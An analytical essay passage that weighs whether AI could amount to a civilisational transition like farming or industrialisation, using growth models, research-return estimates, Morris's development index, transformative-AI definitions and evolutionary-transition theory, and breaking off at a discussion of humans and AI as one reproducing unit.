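The estimates do support the cruder claim that population grew much faster after farming began than before, and much faster again after industrialisation. That may be all the criterion needs. If population had kept doubling every 250,000 years, it would have grown by about 3% over the next ten thousand years. Yet even low estimates put it above a hundred million by the year 1, up from perhaps four million when farming began. No plausible error in the estimates could account for a difference that large.

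### The slowdown since 1960

Neither model predicted recent growth well. In Roodman's model, world product was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the model's predictions. Hanson's preferred version also overestimates recent growth. For 2020, when industry was due to overtake the older economy, the formula gives a growth rate halfway between the two, which would double world product about every twelve and a half years. World product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's data included an allowance for new kinds of goods, but adding that would shorten the doubling time only to about 16 years.

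The most likely reason is that the feedback loop broke when more output stopped leading to more people. For most of history, extra food meant more surviving children. But as countries became rich, people chose to have fewer children, and the world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to two and a half by 2020. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that if economic growth had been accelerating because population growth was, we should expect a lasting slowdown. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* suggests that the growth rate has already peaked. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965, but by only about 3.5% a year after it had doubled in size three more times, whereas three doublings had always brought faster growth before.

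Research has also become harder. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), each researcher's output usually falls as a field matures, and the semiconductor industry kept up its exponential progress only by employing many more researchers. That was possible while populations and universities were growing. If the number of researchers stops rising, progress should slow.

### Machines in place of children

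AI could repair the broken step, because a company can make more AI researchers by buying chips or writing more efficient software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth. If the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, the research workforce doubles without anyone having to raise and educate more children.

Hanson made a broader version of this argument in 2008. Once machines can do most important mental work as well as people, firms can build new workers much faster than families can raise them. The cost of computing had also been falling far faster than the economy was growing, so these workers would keep getting cheaper. A growing economy would also spend more on improving them. Hanson expected the machines to be copies of scanned human brains, which has turned out to be a poor guess, but his economic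 argument does not depend on it.

Whether this leads to acceleration depends on the return to research, which economists often write as r. This is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all AI research, an r above 1 means that each doubling of total effort produces more than one doubling of the AI workforce, so progress speeds up. Progress slows if r is below 1, because each doubling of effort then produces less than one doubling of the workforce. An r above 1 plays the same role here as a b above zero in the equation for the whole economy.

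*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites highly uncertain estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is now within about a year and a half of full automation. The gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start this acceleration, but according to the paper, newer systems are probably getting close.

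These estimates are for progress in AI, not economic output, and the two can differ widely. The proofs that AI produced in 2026 transformed a field of research within months but added almost nothing to GDP. To change the world's growth rate, AI would also have to speed up the production of food, houses, medicines and machines, and much of that work is physical.

### Weak links

Most economists who doubt that growth will accelerate dramatically accept that AI may become extremely capable. They expect the tasks it cannot do to limit how fast the economy grows. AI's effect on software is a small example, since it increased the number of releases far less than the amount of code.

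The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of all work at no cost, while the remaining tenth still needed people and had no substitute. If everyone moved into that tenth, output could rise at most tenfold. Spread over thirty years, that increase would mean growth of about 8% a year, which is exceptionally high. Growth would then fall back to whatever rate people could achieve in the remaining tasks. A bottleneck can therefore allow a large boom and still prevent a new growth mode.

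*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews recent models of how AI could affect economic growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI automates both production and research, but growth stays limited because human labour improves slowly and other inputs cannot easily replace it. Davidson and colleagues model many areas of research that help one another, and find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI will automate the last tasks within a few years or over generations, since a task that AI cannot do holds the economy back only until AI can do it.

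AI research has its own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and several uses of computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if ideas and experiments cannot easily substitute for each other, adding researchers without more chips would soon achieve little. Full automation would remove the shortage of human researchers, but chips would still have to come from factories that take years to build.

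*From AGI to ASI* is more optimistic and expects automated research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. That seems likely in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. For the whole economy, the sceptics have better evidence so far, but it comes from a period when AI could do only part of the work, so it is weak evidence about an economy in which AI and robots could do nearly all of it.

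### Forecasts and measured growth

Few forecasters expect a new growth mode soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Governments and banks typically forecast 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

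The respondents answered before most of the mathematical results of 2026, and some might now expect faster AI progress. But even when asked to assume that AI would surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts forecast growth of only around 4% a year, at which an economy doubles in about 18 years. Most of them evidently doubt that very capable AI would quickly lead to much higher output, so proofs of old conjectures may not have changed their minds.

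Measured growth gives little reason to think that AI has changed the rate of economic growth. The most visible effect of AI on the American economy so far is the construction of data centres. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a calculation by the economist Jason Furman that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology. This seemed to suggest that AI was keeping the whole economy going.

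Furman's later estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), is much smaller. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare GDP with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if we include the extra spending by people whose shares had gone up. If the boom continues at the level Furman expects for the end of 2026, building alone will have raised GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028.

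These figures are for the level of GDP, so an economy that is 0.3% larger after two years has grown only slightly faster. They also count the country's spending on building AI but not what people produce by using it, so a similar boom in building anything else would affect them in much the same way. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

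Other economists have looked for those signs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far, and think the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that came before generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how misleading the headline figure can be. Output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but the economy's efficiency (the A of growth accounting) rose by 0.07% after allowing for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment. The gains from new technologies often come late, so these findings are weak evidence about 2040, but they show that AI had not changed the rate of growth by 2026.

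### How much growth would be enough

Neither Hanson nor Roodman sets a minimum growth rate, so anyone who uses growth as a criterion has to choose one. The rate should be for the whole world, since poor countries can grow very fast for decades by adopting technologies that richer ones already use. It also has to be well above the changes that have happened within the industrial mode. The doubling time of world output fell from 40 years in 1900 to 15 in 1975 and then rose again, but hardly anyone thinks a new stage of civilisation began and ended in those years.

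A reasonable minimum would be growth ten times as fast as today's. World output would then double every two years instead of every twenty, growing by about 41% a year. This change is much smaller than either of Hanson's transitions, but several times larger than any since 1900. The growth should also last for at least five doublings, or ten years at that rate, which would make the economy 32 times as large. Neither recovery from a war or depression nor a one-off tenfold gain from automating nine-tenths of all work could produce that much growth.

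Growth of 10% a year would not meet this test, although the world economy has never grown that fast for long. Twenty years of such growth would be strong evidence that the industrial mode was ending, and many people would reasonably call it a transition already. A civilisation could also change in many ways that output does not measure, so failing this test would not rule out a transition.

A rule like this gives a clear answer, but late. For industrialisation, it would require doublings of 90 years or less, ten times as fast as under farming. On DeLong's figures, the first such doubling ended in 1900 and the fifth in 1995, more than two centuries after Watt's patent. AI could pass the test much sooner because its doublings would be shorter, but still only after a decade of obvious change.

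Under Hanson's model, however, an earlier sign would be a small part of the economy already growing at the new rate. Christiano gives an example in his reply to Garfinkel. An automated sector that doubled every year or two would hardly affect total growth while it was small. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points a year to growth, and a year or two later about ten. The companies that make AI models are an obvious candidate. Carollo and colleagues find that they have grown extremely fast and now produce a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But Hanson warned that industries growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as its size begins to limit them. The AI companies are still too small for their growth to show whether they will be an exception.

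## Irreversible, broad and extreme change

Faster growth is only one way AI might come to rival farming or industry. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that might one day bring about a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the move to farming or to industry, without setting a growth rate. Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that planned to make the risks of AI a priority that year.

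The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* contrasts it with "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which describe what a system can do. AI could be transformative without resembling a human mind, and a machine as intelligent as a person would not qualify if it changed little outside the laboratory. Open Philanthropy later explained that it meant an extremely large change, not what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution". It put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

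Karnofsky's short definition does not specify in which respects a change must be "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution changed incomes, health, where people lived and how states fought, over more than a century. AI might match it in one of these respects and not in the others.

Other writers have used the term "transformative AI" for much smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions, including one by the political scientist Michael Horowitz that covers any AI able to go beyond a narrow task but short of superintelligence, which would include an ordinary chatbot. *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?* (López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente, 2024) applies the term to AI that could bring "significant and far-reaching transformations across civilization".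 Its list of earlier turning points is so broad that AI would almost certainly qualify, since it includes penicillin and space exploration as well as fire, farming and writing.

### Three levels of change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone begin their paper with Sundar Pichai's remark at Davos about fire and electricity, and ask what such a claim could mean. They think all transformative changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo them with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. They say "practically" because nobody can be sure a change is irreversible in theory. They adapt the idea from Aviel Verbruggen, who required that an irreversible change last a long time, be impossible or extremely costly to revoke, and create, damage or destroy something with no functional equivalent.

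A technology can become irreversible because people depend on it. Getting rid of electricity now would disrupt hospitals and international trade, and probably kill a great many people. A technology can also become irreversible by changing what people have reason to do. Since 1945, any great power considering an attack on another has had to take nuclear weapons into account.

Plenty of trivial things are hard to reverse, however. The QWERTY keyboard dates from a typewriter patent of 1878, and although many people think a different arrangement of keys would be better, hardly anyone expects it to change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two more dimensions. Breadth is how many aspects of life a change affects, and extremity is how large the change is for its time. They combine these into three levels:

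| Level | What the change is like | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | practically irreversible, mostly within one domain such as war or education | nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | also extreme enough to cause radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | the agricultural and industrial revolutions |

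Karnofsky's definition belongs at the top level. The middle level corresponds roughly to general-purpose technologies, and many businesses and governments that call AI transformative seem to mean this level or a lower one. The levels therefore separate electricity from farming, which the economists' criterion could not do.

The definitions are too easy to meet because a kind of AI belongs to a level if it has the *potential* to cause that much change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this wording because nobody can be certain of the effects in advance. But an optimist could then put almost any promising system at the top level, and if the system later disappointed, nobody could show from this that the optimist had misapplied the definition. It is better to ask which level AI's actual effects have reached, and to forecast its potential effects separately.

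### The nuclear case

Nuclear weapons are at the bottom level because they transformed war and diplomacy but left most work, schooling and family life largely unchanged. Within war, though, the change was extreme. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with the force of at least 50 million tons of TNT, more than seventy times the bomb tonnage that the US Eighth Air Force had dropped on Germany in three years.

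The three levels do not cover change that is narrow but extreme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that breadth and extremity can vary independently, but for practical reasons they discuss only cases where both increase together. A technology also does not have to progress through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead directly to any broader transformation, and a new technology might conceivably skip the lower levels and reach the top one, which would leave governments with little warning.

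Nobody can remove the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, or the suspicion that a rival might build them, even though a country can give up the weapons themselves. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990. The change is narrow only as long as nobody starts a nuclear war, which would affect every part of life at once.

### Can one technology reach the top?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone admit that they have no example of a single technology that reached the top level. There is no clear evidence that any one invention has caused that much change alone, and the great transitions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other parts of society. They note that historians disagree about the importance of steam, the obvious candidate for an exception. Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam never added as much as half a percentage point a year to British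 growth, which supports their caution.

They reply that AI may be an exception because it is a method that yields many technologies, including systems that handle language, recognise images and control robots. A cluster of these might do what no single invention has done.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because electricity also produced many inventions, including the light bulb, the telephone and the electric motor, and they still put it at the middle level. Being a source of many inventions is evidently not enough. A better argument is that AI can help to invent things that have nothing to do with AI, such as drugs or materials, whereas an electric motor could only power the inventor's workshop. If AI became good enough at this, it could supply a whole cluster of technologies by itself. AI already produces new results in mathematics, but there is much less evidence of it producing physical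 inventions like those that made up the earlier clusters.

### Morris's index

Judging how extreme a change is requires a scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a graph of world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years. Both turn sharply upwards around the Industrial Revolution. The figures for war-making capacity come from the historian Ian Morris, who designed the most elaborate scale of this kind to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world.

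Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, sets out to measure a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. He insists that this has nothing to do with how happy or how good its people are. He scores the most developed region of the West and of the East at intervals from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE, using four traits:

- Energy capture is all the food, fuel and raw materials that people obtain, in kilocalories per person per day. It includes the feed given to the animals they eat.
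- Organisation is too hard to measure directly, so he uses the population of the largest city.
- War-making capacity is the destructive power of the armed forces.
- Information technology combines how many people can read, write and count with how fast and far the available technology carries information.

The society that did best on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and every other society gets points in proportion. Morris weights the traits equally because he sees no good reason to favour any of them.

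The Western score for 1900 shows how this works. Americans in 2000 captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, which earns the full 250 points. In the leading parts of Europe and the United States in 1900, the figure was about 92,000:

$$250 \times \frac{92{,}000}{230{,}000} = 100$$

(Morris's table has 100.25, but the difference is too small to matter.) London had 6.6 million people, which adds 61.8 points at 106,800 people per point. Morris guesses that Western armed forces were fifty times as powerful in 2000 as in 1900, so 1900 gets 5 points for war. Information technology adds 3.2, for a total of 170.

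| Year | Energy capture in the West (kilocalories per person per day) | Total Western score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 | 5.45 |
| 4000 BCE | 10,000 | 10.95 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 43.30 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 170.24 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 906.37 |

Morris thinks his totals are probably within 10% of the truth and certainly within 20%. An error of 20% would ruin his comparison of East and West, but it would hardly matter here, since the Western score rose eighteenfold between 1800 and 2000.

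A more serious problem is that he measures every society against the year 2000. The West scores less than one point for war and information technology combined in 1800 and 500 points in 2000, more than half of its final total. Both scores depend on rough guesses. Morris says that military power could as plausibly have grown a hundredfold in the twentieth century as fiftyfold. For information technology, he gives every system before the telegraph the same rating for speed and reach, whether people copied books by hand or printed them. Different guesses would change the size of the recent jump, though energy capture alone still rose sixfold.

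Energy capture is the most useful of the four traits for studying transitions, because it means the same thing for hunters, peasants and office workers. People cannot eat much more than 3,000 kilocalories a day for long without becoming ill, so most of the long-term rise comes from fuel, buildings, clothes and the grain used to produce meat. Farming societies could increase energy capture only so far. Roman Italy reached about 31,000 kilocalories per person a day, and no later Western society exceeded that for well over a thousand years. People in Britain removed this limit in the eighteenth century by learning to turn the heat of burning coal into motion.

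### Six measures and one bend

Luke Muehlhauser, who began his research at Open Philanthropy, asked more directly how much better off people became. For Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, the difficulty was finding measures that go back three thousand years. He wanted to include happiness and the quality of people's relationships, but nobody measured them until recently. He settled on six measures:

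| Measure | Before industry | In 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | about 66 years |
| World output per person, in 1990 dollars | roughly 90 to 200 | 6,539 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | nearly everyone | a minority |
| Energy capture in the leading Western region | up to 38,000 kilocalories a day | 230,000 |
| Morris's score for Western war-making | 0.5 at most | 250 |
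| Share of people living in a democracy | under 1% | about half |

Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity to stand for technology in general, though it is a strange measure of well-being because a hydrogen bomb counts as an improvement. A society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin.

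All six measures turn sharply for the better shortly after 1800, and none has a comparable turn at any other time. Neither the fall of Rome nor the Black Death shows up, though by his estimate the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's people. Many advances that people would call revolutionary are tiny on this scale. A universal cure for cancer would add less than three years to American life expectancy, whereas average life expectancy worldwide rose by about 36 years after industrialisation.

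Some of the flatness before 1800 in Muehlhauser's graph comes from how he filled gaps in the data. For life expectancy and poverty, he drew gently sloping lines to represent what historians generally believe. His database of democracies starts in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. The graph therefore cannot rule out smaller changes before then. It is much better evidence for the size of the later rise, because no likely error in the old figures could explain a thirtyfold increase in output per person. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution produced these gains, but says this may well be wrong.

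Morris reads his own figures differently. On an ordinary graph, the score for 2000 is so high that everything before 1800 looks flat. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, development rises through most of the period since the Ice Age, and the rise gradually speeds up. He sees the last two centuries as an extreme case of a trend thousands of years old, not a complete break. Muehlhauser's approach works well for measuring how much people gained but poorly for finding early transitions, because the societies involved had so little to begin with.

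### Farming almost disappears

This is a problem for farming, the one other case that everyone accepts. Muehlhauser calls farming the best rival to industry, but he says little about it because it began long before the period he studied. Better records would probably not help farming's case much, because it did little or nothing to improve five of his six measures, at least for several thousand years.

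The estimates he cites put life expectancy between 20 and 30 from prehistory until about 1500, and skeletons from northern Egypt suggest that after farming began, people there lived to 21 on average. Archaeologists have found that many early farmers were shorter and had worse teeth than the hunter-gatherers before them. Most people stayed close to subsistence, so neither output per person nor extreme poverty would have changed much. Modern democracy did not exist, and Morris gives war-making no points until 3000 BCE. Only energy capture rose, from 5,000 to 10,000 kilocalories over six thousand years. In the West it rose by a factor of two and a half in the twentieth century alone, and hardly anyone counts that as a new stage of civilisation.

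Morris's totals give much the same result. They imply that Western development doubled about every 12,000 years before farming, every 6,000 years while farming spread, and every 48 years between 1800 and 2000. Farming thus made development grow only twice as fast, whereas in Robin Hanson's model it made the economy grow 246 times as fast.

The two can differ so much because Hanson counted everything people produced, while Morris and Muehlhauser mostly use averages per person. When farmers grew more food, more of their children survived, and the extra people ate the extra food. The main result of farming was a much larger population living about as badly as before, and averages per person don't show that growth. A test of extremity that relies on health and welfare would therefore miss the first great transition.

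One way to repair the test is to count changes for the worse as well as for the better. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition allows this, since it requires radical changes in the measures but not improvements. But this would not be enough, because the early farmers' shorter height and bad teeth are not a radical change on the scale of 36 extra years of life.

Another option is to add measures on which farming does well, such as the size of settlements. Morris finds no Western settlement with a thousand people until after 8000 BCE, and by 3000 BCE Uruk had about 45,000. But anyone can make a technology pass the test by choosing the measures afterwards, so there should be some reason to include city size other than that it gives the answer we want.

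A third option is to judge farming only on breadth and irreversibility, but the test would then again fail to distinguish it from electricity, which is also broad and irreversible. Farming was certainly broad, and it became irreversible. Prehistoric Britons could give up cereals because there were still few enough of them to live on other food, but the eight billion people alive today could not live on wild food.

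The best fix is to measure how much a way of life can support rather than how well off its people are. Suppose about four million people were alive when farming began, each capturing 5,000 kilocalories a day, and a hundred million were alive by the year 1, capturing an average of 10,000 each. Total energy capture would have risen fiftyfold, which is an extreme change. Both population figures are at or near the low end of the usual estimates.

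The two transitions also look more alike when we compare the limits of each way of life. Energy capture in the West rose about sixfold between the start of farming and the height of Rome, and about sevenfold from there to 2000. City sizes follow a similar pattern. According to Morris, farming societies without states could not support towns of much more than 10,000 people, early states could manage about 100,000, and the great farming empires about a million. Industrial societies have cities of more than 25 million. The numbers are round partly because the estimates are rough, but the differences are too large to be an accident.

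This version of the test is slow to apply, because it takes a very long time to find out where the limit is. It might also miss a transition that makes better use of the same energy. Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s, before most people had a computer, so a historian who relied on energy capture alone would conclude that there had been no major change there since.

### How broad AI's effects are

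AI has spread exceptionally fast. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI, or at least one in eight of the world's population. Electricity reaches more than nine in ten people, but it has been spreading for well over a century.

Business use is widespread but often shallow. About half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but far fewer used it every day. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deserve some credit for suggesting that larger language models might bring change at the middle level, and for thinking it plausible that this level would arrive within a decade.

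But breadth depends on how many parts of life have changed, and a person who uses a chatbot every week may only be doing what they used to do with a search engine. Mathematics and programming have clearly changed. Education probably has too, since a teacher can no longer assume that a student wrote an essay without help. For most other parts of life, there is good evidence that people use AI but much less that they have reorganised anything around it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main indicator for the middle level is a rise in productivity throughout the economy, and the Federal Reserve economists who looked for one in 2026 found only small effects. AI is therefore already widely used, but its effects are not yet as broad as those of electricity.

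### How extreme they are

AI has not noticeably changed any of the long-run measures. Even building data centres has added only slightly to American output. Any effect on life expectancy is too small to see, and even if AI had already produced excellent new drugs, they would take years to raise it.

AI's energy use attracts a great deal of attention, but it is tiny on Morris's scale. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before, or 1.5% of the world total. A kilowatt-hour is 860 kilocalories, so for a world population of 8.1 billion this comes to

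$$\frac{415 \times 10^{9} \times 860}{8.1 \times 10^{9} \times 365} \approx 120$$

kilocalories per person per day, about as much as a banana. The United States accounted for about 45% of the electricity, which is some 1,300 kilocalories a day for each American. That is worth about 1.4 points on an index where the West scored 906 in 2000. Counting the fuel that power stations lose as heat might triple the figure, but data centres also do a great deal besides AI.

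The agency expected data centres' electricity use to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours. This could cause serious difficulties for nearby towns and power companies, but it would not create a new way of life as coal did. To match the earlier rises, energy capture per American would have to reach roughly 1.4 million kilocalories a day, six times its level in 2000.

But low energy use is not strong evidence that AI's effects will stay small. Writing used almost no energy either, and it helped to run the first states. AI would fit more naturally under Morris's trait for information technology, but he based those ratings on his own sense of how much better each generation of technology was. Someone who thinks AI is revolutionary would give it a high rating, which would then raise the index. The index cannot settle whether AI is revolutionary until AI changes something that people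 can count independently.

The change is already extreme in mathematics, where AI settled dozens of open problems in a few months. As of 2026, AI resembles nuclear weapons in that its largest effect so far is in a small part of life. But the same AI systems also write software, answer medical questions and help with research in other fields, so their effect has many more ways to spread.

### What people could still undo

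Some effects are already permanent. The conjectures that AI has proved cannot become open problems again. The mathematicians who objected to how companies were using such problems had a point, because a famous unsolved problem can lead people to invent new techniques for decades, and once someone has solved it, no other problem is quite the same. That loss fits Verbruggen's definition well. Mathematics probably meets the test for narrowly transformative change.

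Knowledge of how to build AI is also permanent, for the same reason as knowledge of how to build a bomb. Researchers have published many of the methods, and companies have released models that anyone can download, so no government could find and delete every copy.

A motivated group could still do a good deal to limit the use of AI. Running AI for a billion people takes large data centres, which are easy to find and need a constant supply of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A coalition of the most powerful states could probably shut most of it down. A single state could do so only within its borders, and its rivals would keep the advantage AI gives them. The phrase "any motivated group" covers both cases. AI is still reversible if the group can include all the major powers, but it may already be irreversible if each has to act alone.

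Military and surveillance uses of AI could therefore become irreversible before ordinary uses do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that swarms of armed drones could change war as permanently as nuclear weapons did, and that AI surveillance could permanently strengthen the state against its citizens. They add that whether surveillance has this effect depends more on politics than on technology. It could be hard to reverse because a government that can watch everyone would also be able to stop people from organising against the surveillance.

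Companies could still undo most of their use of AI, though they would be less productive. The software company that doubled its output with AI could go back to working without it, and its developers would produce about half as much as they do now. They still know how to write programs because they did it for years without help. Going back will become harder as experienced staff retire and companies accumulate more code than people can review. It will also become harder for doctors, translators and teachers if the next generation learns the job only with AI.

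A change can also become easier to undo. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that very powerful AI might reverse things that now seem permanent, such as the economic inequalities that colonialism left between countries. It might equally entrench them. Practical irreversibility depends on what people can do at the time, so a judgement made in 2026 may not hold in 2050.

A long outage would be the clearest test of how much people depend on AI. A month-long loss of electricity would kill people within days. If every AI system had stopped working for a month in December 2026, companies would have lost a lot of money, programmers would have fallen behind and many students would have struggled, but water, power and food supplies would probably have continued.

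## New forms of inheritance and organisation: criteria from evolutionary biology

A society depends on a technology if losing it would kill many people. Biologists use a stricter notion of dependence, in which one living thing can no longer reproduce without another. This notion is central to the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They argued that life became more complex through a small number of large steps, and human language was the last step on their list. Several biologists, including Szathmáry, now ask whether AI could be part of the next transition.

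### From genes to language

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry recognised these steps by two marks. One is a change of individuality, in which units that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The other is a change of inheritance, meaning a new way of storing and passing on information. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list and gave both marks for each step:

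| What originated | What came together | What changed in inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | self-copying molecules | genes enclosed in a cell |
| Genetic code | networks of molecules with partly different codes | a code by which genes specify proteins |
| Complex (eukaryotic) cells | two kinds of microbe | separate sets of genes working together |
| Plastids, with which plants use sunlight | a complex cell and a photosynthetic bacterium | a further set of genes in the cell |
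| Plants, animals and fungi | single cells | patterns of gene activity that cells pass on when they divide |
| Insect colonies and similar societies | animals | signals and social learning |
| Human societies with language | people, many of them unrelated | language with grammar |

The 1995 list also included sexual reproduction. Szathmáry no longer counts it separately, partly because a mating pair does not become part of anything larger and does not produce new mating pairs as offspring. These criteria can therefore exclude a development as important as sexual reproduction.

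Language qualifies because it can transmit so many different messages. New systems of inheritance usually begin by passing on only a few types. Szathmáry calls a system unlimited when the number of possible types far exceeds the number of individuals that have ever lived. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words, so even if only one in a trillion made sense, there would be several million sentences for every person who has ever lived.

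### How a bacterium became part of the cell

The complex cell shows both marks clearly. The cells of animals, plants and fungi contain mitochondria, small bodies that supply energy. Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside an archaeon, a microbe from a different branch of life.

Biologists disagree about how the bacterium got into its host. Some think the host could already swallow other cells. Others think swallowing evolved later because it needed the energy that mitochondria provide, an argument Szathmáry finds weak. A host that swallowed bacteria would normally have digested them, so sparing them must have had some early advantage. One suggestion is that the host kept them as a kind of livestock.

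When the host divided, its daughter cells inherited the bacteria. A bacterium could then leave more descendants only if its host did, so changes that helped the host also helped the bacterium. The bacteria's dependence on the host may have grown partly by accident. Small populations that reproduce without sex tend to lose mildly useful genes by chance, and a host can evolve to do the jobs its bacteria no longer do. Mitochondria now have only a remnant of their old genes and cannot reproduce outside the cell. The partnership gave the host's descendants far more energy per gene, which probably allowed them to support many more genes.

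Some conflict remains even here. Genes outside the nucleus can stop a plant from producing pollen. This helps those genes, which usually pass to offspring only through seeds, at the expense of the rest of the plant.

### Dependence without conflict

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) considers only changes of individuality, so it leaves out language, sex and the genetic code. In this account, individuals first form a cooperative group. The group then becomes more integrated, usually through division of labour and signals that coordinate the work. The transition is complete when the members cannot reproduce without one another and have so little conflict that the group behaves like a single organism.

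It is much harder to remove conflict than to get animals to cooperate. Suppose an animal can either help its mother raise B extra young or raise C young of its own. Natural selection favours helping if

$$r_h B > r_o C$$

where r_h is how closely the animal is related to the young it would help and r_o is how closely it is related to its own. If its mother keeps one partner for life, the young are full siblings and both values are 1/2. The animal then does best by choosing whichever option produces more young, which is also best for the group.

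If each of the mother's young has a different father, r_h falls to 1/4, and selection favours helping only when B is more than twice C. When B is between C and 2C, the group would raise more young if the animal helped, but the animal passes on more of its genes by breeding. West and colleagues therefore think it matters that insect societies with sterile workers evolved only where females kept one mate for life or reproduced without sex.

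Partners from different species have little conflict if one inherits the other only from its parents, as happens with mitochondria. The bacteria in the roots of beans and peas do not meet the criteria for a transition, because each plant picks them up from the soil and can grow without them. West and colleagues also list humans among the species that have not made a transition, because we do not depend enough on our groups for reproduction and have too much conflict within them.

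### Farming, writing and states

Leaf-cutter ants also farm, growing a fungus for food, and West and colleagues count the ants and their fungus as a completed transition. Human farming has only partly made such a transition. Domesticated wheat relies on people to sow it, and humanity as a whole can no longer do without crops. But no human lineage is tied to a particular lineage of wheat, because a family can live on rice instead, and farmers exchange seed with their neighbours and give up crops that do badly.

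Writing could qualify only as a new form of inheritance. It lets information outlast the person who recorded it, but that information is still expressed in language, which could already convey an unlimited number of messages before writing. If writing counted anyway, it would be hard to exclude printing or the telephone.

States have division of labour, communication and police to suppress some conflicts. But much of this cooperation is older than states. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) traces it to early hominins, whose descendants came to live in egalitarian societies that suppressed competition. Szathmáry thinks human society with language is a transition in a cultural sense, but not in a purely biological one, because human groups change their membership too easily.

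States also do not reproduce. A beehive produces new hives that resemble it, whereas a successful society usually expands. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares this expansion to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. Ancient Greek cities founded colonies that kept many of their laws and cults, which is perhaps the closest states have come to reproducing. But the colonists could marry outsiders and copy the customs of other cities.

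Neither version of the theory classifies the move to farming or industry as a transition, so it fails as a criterion for civilisational transitions on the two clearest cases. Biologists did not design it for that purpose. AI could therefore fail the strict conditions and still be as important as farming, which also failed them. If AI met them, the change would be of a deeper kind than the move to farming.

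### Humans and AI as one reproducing unit

Rainey, a microbiologist, thinks humans are extremely unlikely to evolve colonies like those of bees. He thinks a union between people and AI devices could arise much more easily, because outside conditions, which he calls a scaffold, can make two things reproduce together before either has evolved to do so.

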